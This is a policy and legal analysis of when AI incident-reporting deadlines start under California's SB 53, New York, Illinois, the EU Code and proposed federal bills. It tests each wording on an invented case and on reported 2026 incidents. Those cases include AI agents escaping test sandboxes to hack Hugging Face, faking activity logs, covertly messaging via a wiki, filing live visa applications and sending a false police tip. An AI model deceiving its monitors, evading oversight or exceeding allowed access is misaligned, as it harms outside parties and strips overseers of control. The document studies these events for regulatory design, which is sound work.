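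The calculation probably overstates the problem. A developer also monitors its models to fix bugs and tests them to find out what it can sell, and the calculation leaves out these reasons to look. If a model is actively hiding its actions inside the company, detecting it early could save far more than $2 million. The incentive not to look is likely to matter most for searches with little commercial value, such as rereading old logs after a fix, or testing an unreleased model for an ability that no customer wants.

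There is little evidence of how companies behave. The closest is Rasle's account of employees who kept news of breaches from senior management, but it comes from one practitioner and is about passing information on rather than looking for it. It does suggest that people respond to what they think starts the deadline, even when they are wrong about the law.

Constructive knowledge has its own drawback, because a court has to decide what a reasonable search would have found. This is manageable for cars, since courts can compare decades of repair and accident records. But methods for testing and monitoring AI models change so quickly that a search that seemed careful in January may look negligent by the time of a trial. More specific duties, such as opening every high-severity alert within three days or testing each model before its first internal use, avoid most of the dispute over what counts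 as reasonable because an agency can check compliance against dated records. But developers would tend to do only what those duties require, so a general standard of diligence would still be useful for whatever they leave out.

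## What each wording allows, tested on a worked example and the incidents of 2026

An invented case with fixed dates makes it possible to compare the wordings directly:

- Day 0: a model that its developer uses internally deceives the developer's monitoring software.
- Day 12: an automated check raises an alert.
- Day 14: an engineer suspects what happened.
- Day 19: an investigation confirms it.
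- Day 33: a committee concludes that the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The table counts 72 hours as three days. Its last column gives the due dates if the committee meets 30 days later, on day 63, and everything else stays the same.

| Wording | Period starts | Report due | Due if the committee meets on day 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours from occurrence | Day 0 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
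| 72 hours from reasonable belief (New York, Illinois, FRONTIER Act) | Day 14 or 19 | Day 17 or 22 | Day 17 or 22 |
| 72 hours from awareness, in a rule modelled on the GDPR | Day 19 | Day 22 | Day 22 |
| 7 days from reasonable belief (AI Incident Reporting Act) | Day 14 or 19 | Day 21 or 26 | Day 21 or 26 |
| 15 days from discovery (SB 53), facts reading | Day 19 | Day 34 | Day 34 |
| 15 days from discovery (SB 53), classification reading | Day 33 | Day 48 | Day 78 |
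| 72 hours from determination (New York's phrase alone) | Day 33 | Day 36 | Day 66 |
| Four business days from determination, as in the SEC's rule | Day 33 | Day 37 to 39 | Day 67 to 69 |

Under a reasonable belief standard, the period starts on day 14 or day 19, depending on what the engineer has seen by day 14. If the engineer has read the altered logs, those facts may already be enough for reasonable belief. If the engineer only thinks something looks odd, the period starts on day 19.

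The earliest and latest dates in the third column are 45 days apart. Only 12 of those days come from the difference in reporting periods (72 hours versus 15 days). The other 33 come from the difference in triggers.

The EU Code of Practice isn't in the table because a deception that harms nobody fits none of the Code's categories, unless it also amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach. In that case, the report would be due on day 24, five days after the investigation confirmed what the model had done.

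Postponing the committee meeting moves three of the deadlines by 30 days and doesn't change the others. If the committee wrongly concludes that the risk hasn't increased, those three deadlines never start. Under the other wordings, a regulator could still argue that the report was due on the original date.

All of this assumes that the developer knows deception can be reportable. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) listed only the three harm-based kinds of critical safety incident in its summary of California's law. A developer that relied on the summary would think it had nothing to report.

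### Delays before the committee meets

The early dates for New York and Illinois also assume that the facts support a belief about the risk, which both laws require for reports of deception. If the developer needs tests to judge the risk and they finish on day 28, the report is due on day 31. The date of the committee meeting still makes no difference, but if the developer runs the tests 30 days later, the deadline moves to day 61. The AI Incident Reporting Act avoids this problem because its deception item has no risk requirement.

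If a slower investigation confirms the deception on day 49 instead of day 19, the due date under SB 53's facts reading moves from day 34 to day 64. Under a reasonable-belief trigger, the due date stays at day 17 if the engineer's facts were already sufficient, and otherwise moves to day 52. A GDPR-style deadline would nominally also move to day 52, but a regulator that followed the Booking.com decision would probably start the period much earlier, because the developer had good evidence and took five weeks to check it.

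If the engineer opens the alert 30 days later, every date except the one counted from occurrence also moves 30 days later. Only the GDPR's duty to act on alerts, or a constructive-knowledge rule, would give a regulator grounds to choose an earlier date.

### Ranking the wordings by discretion

From least to most room for the developer to postpone the start, the order is roughly this:

1. **Occurrence.** Nothing the developer does after the deception changes the date.
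2. **Awareness, as GDPR regulators apply it.** The developer sets the pace of its investigation, but a regulator can decide that it should have known sooner. It assesses the risk after the period has started.
3. **Reasonable belief in New York and Illinois**, if the earlier date governs in New York. The developer gains nothing by refusing to draw a conclusion, but it may gain time by leaving alerts unopened or testing the risk later.
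4. **Reasonable belief that the developer must actually hold**, as in the AI Incident Reporting Act. Staff who dismiss good evidence might keep the period from starting.
5. **Discovery, on the facts reading.** Somebody at the company has to learn the facts, even if a reasonable person would have inferred them earlier.
6. **Determination without unreasonable delay**, as in the SEC's rule. The company decides when to decide, within limits that are hard to enforce.
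7. **Discovery, on the classification reading.** SB 53 sets no time limit for classifying an incident, although one lawyer's conclusion might be enough to count as discovery.
8. **Determination alone**, as in New York's phrase. The company chooses who decides and when they meet, and nothing in the statute requires them to hurry.

Some adjacent wordings in the ranking differ only slightly. Awareness ranks second largely because of the Twitter and Booking.com decisions, and an AI law with the same word but a lenient regulator would rank several places lower. The last two wordings differ mainly in whether an informal conclusion starts the deadline.

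The wordings are ranked by how much control they allow over when the deadline starts, so the ranking doesn't match the order of the due dates. The SEC-style report is due slightly later than the one under New York's determination phrase, but the SEC's wording leaves less room to postpone it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) gives the dates of the attack, and CyberScoop is the source for the June alert.

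| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags activity, and the run continues |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails |
| July 7 or 8 | Evaluations resume |
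| July 9 to 13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes a notice of the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |

If the breach of Hugging Face had been reportable everywhere, OpenAI would have met nearly every deadline. Counting from July 20, the report would have been due on July 23 under a 72-hour period, July 27 under a 7-day period and August 4 under California's 15-day period. OpenAI would have missed only a deadline of 72 hours from occurrence, which would have expired on July 12, while the attack was still going on.

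Under a reasonable-belief standard, the 72-hour period probably didn't start on July 16, when Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. OpenAI was running hacking tests that week, so the notice was a good reason to check whether its agents were responsible, but the attacker could have been anyone with a capable model. If the period did start on July 16, the report was due on July 19 and OpenAI was two days late.

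### Why California received no report

None of these dates mattered in California, because the outcome depended on the definition of a critical safety incident. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition, so a similar breach in 2027 would probably not be reportable there either.

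KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons that the incident fell outside the law, but overstates both. The first is that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but deception can count without causing harm. The second is that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but that exclusion applies only to deception in evaluations designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test measured hacking, and some of the earlier activity took place during training.

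The deception category may therefore have fit better than Snow's answer suggests. Mission Local reports that METR, which investigated the incident with Redwood Research, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This resembles the worked example. The investigators published their report on August 26, more than two weeks after the hearing.

The faked logs would still have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can work around technical controls, which supports the view that they demonstrated such a risk. But the agents were looking for the answers to a test, and there is no evidence that they were close to causing mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Cal OES could reasonably have reached the same conclusion after reading the report.

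If the deception did qualify, the deadline would depend on how SB 53 is read. On the facts reading, the 15 days began when OpenAI learned about the faked logs and what they implied, probably between July 19 and August 26, so the report was due between August 3 and September 10. On the classification reading, OpenAI had no deadline unless it concluded that the event qualified.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That is plausible, because its definition included some incidents that increased the risk of critical harm without causing any. The bill's deadline was 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so a report on the breach would have been due around July 23. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in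 November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack.

### The warnings in May

A wider definition could have covered the activity in May, and the trigger would then have mattered. The AI Incident Reporting Act, for example, lists behaviour indicating that a model is attempting to evade human oversight. An agent that reaches the internet when its developer has forbidden it arguably fits that description.

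If the bill had been law and the internal team's observations in late May had been enough for a reasonable belief, the report would have been due by June 7 at the latest, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI writes that the people leading the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. If only their understanding counted, the period might have started as late as July 20, with the report due on July 27. The 50-day difference depends on whose knowledge counts. Under ordinary agency law, the team's knowledge would probably count, provided that passing on such observations was part of its job.

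OpenAI could fairly reply that the team saw something much less alarming than what happened in July. Models often look for shortcuts in training, and a few instances of forbidden internet access could have seemed like a configuration problem. A court would need to know what the team saw, what it wrote down and whom it told.

The independent investigation doesn't answer those questions. According to Mission Local, it covered only June 26 to July 13, and the investigators agreed not to examine how OpenAI had acted on what it knew and when. A regulator would need that information to determine when OpenAI formed a reasonable belief. Forlini wrote on July 29 that the date on which OpenAI recognised its own agents' involvement was still unknown, and OpenAI gave that date on August 26.

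### The notice to the EU

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes. The best evidence of the date is weak. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on July 31 that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. If so, OpenAI gave notice by July 21, at most about a day after it linked its agents to the breach.

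If the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, the report was due on July 25, five days after OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement. Even if the period had started with Hugging Face's notice on July 16, OpenAI would have been on time. The AI Office couldn't have enforced the deadline yet, because its enforcement powers began on August 2.

The EU received a report because its definition doesn't require an injury, but the definition may not cover the next such incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' hacks, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers those hacks, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty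 is that the Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. The model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, came out in July.

The AI Office learned of two other OpenAI incidents, both from May, without receiving a formal report. In one, agents allegedly targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. In the other, they used a German wiki as a message board, leaving about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers published an account of the wiki incident on September 4. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers published their account of the RubyGems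 incident on September 11.

The following week, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* of September 18. If the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach and the researchers' account was enough to make OpenAI aware of it, the report was due on September 16. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they tried to exploit security flaws. If the agents' use was harmless, OpenAI probably had nothing to report.

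The dispute is therefore also about severity, and Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since it reported only its most serious known incident. If the AI Office rejected that reading, the awareness trigger would still matter, because the office would have to find out whether OpenAI knew about either incident before the researchers published.

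### Anthropic's late discoveries

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live US State Department website. The model was supposed to use a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. According to Hoefer, the model filed the applications in May and August, none was processed, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

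Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip.

That criticism combines the roughly two months before detection with the days, or perhaps two weeks, between detection and notice. A 72-hour deadline running from occurrence would have expired by early August at the latest. Under any trigger that depends on knowledge, the clock would have started in late September. Anthropic might then have missed a 72-hour deadline by a few days, but it would have met a 15-day one.

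Neither episode appears to be a critical safety incident under the state laws. Nobody was hurt, and the model that contacted the police deceived them, not its developer. The deception item in the AI Incident Reporting Act might not cover the tip to the police either, since it concerns models that deceive their operators or evade their oversight.

Federal guidance from October is broader. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA use the term "super intelligence control incident" for cases where an agent, without being told to, does something significant that undermines its operator's safeguards. The term applies even if the agent's actions affect nobody outside the developer. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like such an incident. But the guidance is voluntary, so a developer that detects an incident late, or decides that an action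 wasn't "significant", does not miss a legal deadline.

Anthropic took even longer to find a break-in from January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into another company's system during a security evaluation. Anthropic had already reported three similar incidents on July 30, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity. SecurityWeek reports that this review missed a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while compiling material for METR. Anthropic scanned that batch, discovered the January incident and made it public in September.

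At least six months passed between the event and its discovery, so this incident resembles the invented theft that went unnoticed for eight months. A deadline that ran from occurrence would have expired by early February at the latest. Deadlines based on discovery, awareness or reasonable belief would all have started running in August. Under a constructive-knowledge rule, the deadline could have started running a few weeks earlier, in late July, if a careful company would have included the missing batch in its first review.

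The discovery also happened because an outside organisation was going to look at the material. This case and the wiki and RubyGems incidents fit GovAI's observation that the public learned about recent incidents only through independent researchers, government testers, companies whose systems had been breached, and the developers' own disclosures. None of those routes depended on a legal deadline in the United States.

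### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute reported the incident on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and published a longer analysis in October.

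The institute is not a frontier developer, so the state laws don't require it to report anything. Anthropic's reporting period could start only when Anthropic learned of the incident. If that was August 4, a 72-hour report was due on August 7 and a report to California on August 19. The time between the test and August 4 wouldn't count against Anthropic unless the institute was acting as its agent, which is hard to argue when the tester is a government body.

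Again, the calculation is hypothetical because of the definition. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, and the incident caused no harm that would meet the state laws' threshold. The deception category doesn't fit well either, because it concerns deception of the developer, and the developer wasn't running the test. A government body knew about the incident first, but it would not have had to report it to California or the EU.

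The institute knew enough to publish a notice on August 4 but took about two more months to complete its October analysis of why the model behaved as it did. Under a trigger that required a full explanation, the reporting period would not have started until October.

### Where the time went

| Incident | Happened | Noticed by the developer | Understood | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 9 to 13 | July 19 | July 20 | July 21 |
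| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | August | September |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Late September | Early October |
| Visa applications | May and August | By October | By October | October |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the UK test | July | By August 4 | October, in the institute's analysis | August 4, by the institute |

In most of these cases, detection took longer than any later step. In the worked example, by contrast, 12 days passed before the first alert and 14 between confirmation and the committee's conclusion. Reasonable belief, awareness and determination triggers differ mainly in how they treat the time after detection. If all five incidents had been reportable, the choice between those triggers might have changed the due dates by days or weeks, but it wouldn't have affected the months that passed before anyone noticed the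 January break-in.

This pattern probably understates how much time developers spend deciding. No US law required them to classify these incidents by a certain date, and *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it. The table also includes only public incidents, so it would omit one that a committee has been discussing since the spring or one that a committee decided was too minor to mention.

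## Early reports or accurate reports

A developer that spends weeks classifying an incident may be stalling or trying to get the facts right. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature wants developers to provide "timely and accurate information". Starting the deadline earlier makes it harder for a developer to provide information that is both.

### The case for waiting

The Frontier Model Forum represents companies that would have to report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that some deadlines assume a company has already found the root cause of an incident or measured its full impact, and that such deadlines lead to "premature and unreliable reports" or put unrealistic burdens on companies.

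An unreliable report can do harm. Suppose a factory machine injures a worker, and the next day the developer of the model that runs the machine reports that the model escaped control. State inspectors focus on the model. Two weeks later they find that a faulty sensor caused the injury, but by then another machine with the same sensor has hurt someone else.

Reporting early also takes people away from containing the incident. The Forum notes that a developer's technical, legal and security teams lead the response, often under great time pressure. Those teams are also the ones who know enough to write the report, so on the first day an engineer may have to explain the incident to a lawyer instead of cutting off the model's access.

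Developers may also worry about making a mistake in a written report. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A reasonable, honest mistake in an early report should therefore be safe, though a cautious lawyer may still advise waiting to report.

These arguments support a late trigger less than they seem to, because the Forum objects to deadlines that presuppose a finished analysis, which the state laws don't require. A developer can usually write the required short report about an injury without knowing the root cause. Deception is the exception, because the increase in risk that makes it reportable may take weeks to assess.

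### The case for reporting early

Authorities can reduce a danger only while it lasts. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about four days in July, so a report filed 15 days after the attack began would have come too late to help stop it. If model weights are stolen, the police probably have their best chance of finding the copies in the first few days.

An agency may also notice a pattern that no single company can. If two developers each find one ambiguous edit to their monitoring software, each may reasonably attribute it to a bug, but an agency with both reports has more reason for concern. This benefit depends on whom the agency can tell. California lets officials pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the reporting section does not provide for warning other developers. GovAI recommended in September 2026 that reporting regimes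 ensure lessons reach the whole industry.

An early trigger also prevents a company with a reason to delay from choosing the date. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is waiting for better evidence or for a quieter news week.

Early reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. The Forum makes this point too and recommends that governments build the capacity to respond alongside the duty to report. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but SB 53 doesn't set a deadline for the review.

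The Governor of California's November 2026 press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, announces recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. That power would make early reports more valuable to the public but riskier for developers, since a false alarm could lead to a shutdown. If the Legislature adopts the recommendations but leaves "discovering" undefined, developers will have a stronger motive to interpret it to mean the latest possible moment.

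### How confidentiality changes the balance

The SEC's main argument for waiting was that false alarms in companies' public filings would mislead investors. By contrast, California and New York exempt AI incident reports from their public records laws, and New York extends the exemption to copies that its AI office sends to other agencies.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected incident is real, *B* the benefit of the authorities learning of a real incident now rather than after the investigation, and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Reporting now is better than waiting when

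pB > (1 − p)A, which is the same as p > A / (A + B)

Suppose early warning of a real incident is worth $1 million. If a false alarm costs $50,000 in staff time at the company and the agency, reporting is worthwhile once the probability that the incident is real is above about 5%. If the report is public and a false alarm costs shareholders $4 million, the company should wait until it is 80% sure.

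The figures are invented, but they suggest that a confidential report should be due even before the developer has a reasonable belief. One objection is that *A* isn't fixed. Of the reports filed at a 5% probability, 19 in 20 would be false alarms, and each false alarm would make the agency's staff a little less likely to take the next report seriously.

Some of the reasons for delay apply to confidential reports too. An exemption from public records laws doesn't by itself stop a plaintiff from seeking the report in a lawsuit or the Attorney General from using it. Both states will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year, but when there are few incidents, readers may be able to guess whose they were, especially if there was only one.

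### How many reports to expect

A January 2026 survey by the law firm DLA Piper found that European data protection authorities received an average of 443 breach notifications a day, or about 160,000 a year, up 22% from the previous survey.

Some of these reports are unnecessary. In September 2018, a few months after the GDPR took effect, the UK's deputy information commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said the regulator's breach line was getting about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach didn't have to be reported. Dipple-Johnstone thought some companies were over-reporting because they wanted to be transparent or believed everything was reportable. He also complained of incomplete reports, including from callers whose lawyers hadn't authorised them to give details.

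These callers were mostly confused about the threshold, not the trigger. Starting the 72 hours later would have given them more time to think, but it wouldn't have clarified which breaches they had to report. The European Commission's proposal addresses this more directly because it would raise the threshold to high risk and keep the awareness trigger.

When CISA proposed its rule in 2024, it estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, which would file about 210,000 reports by the end of 2033. Over eight years of reporting, that is about 26,000 reports a year, or one a year for every twelve organisations.

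There are probably a few dozen frontier developers at most. The governor's press release refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Even if all of them had been reportable, a small office could have read every report. Too few reports is the likelier problem under the current definitions, given that California didn't consider the Hugging Face breach reportable. The first official figures should appear soon, because State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists Cal OES's first annual report on critical safety incidents as due on January 1, 2027.

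A much wider definition could still produce a flood of reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act, Representative Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers any behaviour "expressing that the model is attempting to evade human oversight". A developer that scans hundreds of thousands of transcripts might find many minor examples. Triage would then matter much more. It is already one of California's early choices, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*. California and New York already have one triage rule, which requires their agencies to review reports from developers but makes reviewing reports from the public optional.

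### Near misses

GovAI would make near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but didn't, reportable. The Forum thinks voluntary channels usually suit them better and that broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, counts near misses as incidents and discusses combining mandatory thresholds with voluntary reporting.

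If reporting laws covered near misses, many deadlines would start earlier, because they wouldn't depend on an injury occurring or on the developer learning that its model caused one. The laws would also cover more doubtful cases.

Moran's bill tries to compromise by covering a near miss only if serious harm was reasonably likely and was "prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer, such as a user's lack of skill. This would limit the number of reports but make the deadline harder to trigger. Suppose a model gives a user most of a working plan for an attack on a power grid, and the user gives up. To know that the event is reportable, the developer has to work out whether its safeguards played any part in the user's failure. The Forum says reporting deadlines shouldn't presuppose this kind of root-cause analysis.

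### Short first reports

The most useful approach for drafters is a short first report followed by a full account, as in the GDPR's phased reporting. This addresses most of the Forum's complaint about unreliable reports, provided the agency treats the first report as provisional.

The laws differ on whether the sender of an incomplete report must complete it later. Under the GDPR, a controller must send the missing information without undue further delay. In California and New York, a developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report". If a developer reports on June 7 that a model altered some logs and that the risk is unclear, and tests on June 18 show that the model does this regularly, the developer doesn't have to tell either state, so the agency that received the early report may never get an accurate one.

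Moran's bill would require supplemental reports as material information becomes available. It would also direct the Secretary of Commerce to design the requirements so that developers can report on time even when the facts are incomplete. California and New York could get much the same result by changing "may" to "shall".

Shorter reporting periods for more dangerous incidents serve a similar purpose, requiring the fastest reports where speed matters most. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes California and the EU as having tiers based on severity. But the developer has to recognise the severity first, so a tier with a vague trigger may not save any time.

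### Wording that limits delay

The effect of an outer limit depends on when its count begins. In the worked example, a 72-hour period that runs from determination, with no outer limit, makes the report due on day 36. If the confirmation on day 19 counted as discovery, a limit of ten days after discovery would make the report due by day 29, however late the committee met.

That limit wouldn't help if nobody opened the alert for a month. A backstop deadline counted from the event would help, as long as the law let developers explain a late discovery.

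Where a law has two triggers, as in New York, adding "whichever is earlier" is the simplest way to make clear that a later event can't restart the deadline. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry group CCIA, shows how easily readers can confuse triggers. It paraphrases the version of New York's bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 as giving 72 hours after "awareness or determination of reasonable belief". The bill didn't require a determination, and waiting for one could give a developer weeks longer to report.

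When a law says "whichever is earlier," developers cannot rely on the date of their formal conclusion as the start of the deadline, because a regulator can always argue that the facts were sufficient a week before. The phrase works best when the earlier trigger is reasonably clear.

A time limit on the investigation stops a developer from postponing its knowledge by investigating slowly. The model is the Consumer Product Safety Commission's rule, which after ten days treats a company as knowing what a diligent investigation would have found. If the developer had ten calendar days from the alert on day 12 and then 72 hours to report, its report would be due by day 25. If the tests of the model's risk were still running, the developer would have to report that the risk was unresolved. The law would have to allow this expressly, because otherwise the developer could argue that ten days of diligent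 work wouldn't have established a critical safety incident.

A fixed limit may also encourage reporting parties to use all the time allowed. Drafters can reduce this problem by requiring the report without undue delay and making the limit a maximum.

### Protecting companies that report early

Several proposals would give companies more reason to report early. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests safe harbours that protect companies from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. It also describes a kind of bond that developers pay up front and get back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage "candid, early reporting".

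Moran's bill has the most detailed protections for developers that report. It would bar using a report, or material created solely to prepare it, against the developer, and submitting a report wouldn't waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. Agencies could still use the information to respond to a danger, and anyone could use independently obtained evidence to hold the developer liable.

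The exception for independent evidence is necessary, but it would cause disputes. If a state learns of an incident from a federal report and then finds the same facts in a researcher's blog post, the developer will argue that the state knew where to look only because of the report. Critics could also reasonably object that a company might report an incident to shield its mistakes.

The bill also gives a report filed after six months the same protection as one filed after two days. If full protection applied only to reports filed within, say, 72 hours of the first signal, and later reports got less, developers would have a stronger reason to report before the law required it, and regulators would have fewer disputes about exactly when the duty arose.

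The Forum, whose members exchange information about threats and weaknesses under a voluntary agreement, also warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report. The concern is realistic under a reasonable-belief trigger, because a message describing an incident to other companies is good evidence that the sender knew the facts that day. But if the law ignored such messages, a developer could warn its competitors in June and tell the state in August that it had only just understood the incident. A better compromise might be to give the message the same protection as a report if the developer also sends it to the agency.

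### What the report forms record

All of these devices depend on knowing when the developer learned of the incident. But the reporting sections of California's and New York's laws, which Counsel Stack and the New York State Senate reproduce, don't require developers to report that date.

| Information | California and New York | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | Required | Not listed separately |
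| Date the developer learned of it | Not listed | Required, as a date or approximate period, if known |
| Later information | Optional | Required if material |

A report filed on June 25 about a May 20 incident is on time in California if the developer discovered the incident on June 10 or later, and in New York if the developer first had a reasonable belief on June 22 or later, assuming the earlier trigger governs.

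The date of the incident can prove only that a report was on time. A report filed within 15 days of the incident must meet California's deadline, because that deadline runs from discovery, which can't come before the incident. If the gap is longer, the report may still be on time, because the developer may have discovered the incident later. The agencies also can't use incident dates alone to calculate how long developers typically take to report after discovery, which would be useful evidence about whether the deadlines work.

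Moran's bill has the opposite gap. It requires the date of discovery, so the Secretary of Commerce could check whether a developer reported within the 7-day period. But it doesn't require the date of the event, which the Secretary would need to work out how long detection took. Most developers would presumably include that date in their description anyway.

The developer would also supply the date of discovery itself, and the bill doesn't define that date. A developer could give the date its investigation ended rather than the date an engineer opened the alert. It would be better to ask for four dates: the event, the first signal, the day an employee recognised what had happened, and the day the company concluded that it was reportable. A false date would be easier to prove than an unreasonable delay.

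California might not need new legislation to ask developers when they first learned of an incident. SB 53 requires the reporting mechanism to include four items, and its wording doesn't prevent Cal OES from asking for others. A developer could argue that it doesn't have to answer the extra questions, but few would want to leave that one blank. New York's law describes its mechanism in the same way.

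The answers are much more useful if the agency can check them against records. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticises the state laws for not specifying what evidence developers must keep or what investigation follows a report. GovAI also recommends specifying the data that developers must preserve.

A duty to preserve evidence can start much earlier than a duty to report. Keeping logs costs little, reveals nothing to outsiders and does no harm if the alert was a false alarm. The law could therefore require it from the first signal and set a minimum retention period for the alerts themselves. If the developer later reported that it had discovered the incident on June 10, the agency could ask for the alerts, tickets and messages from May.
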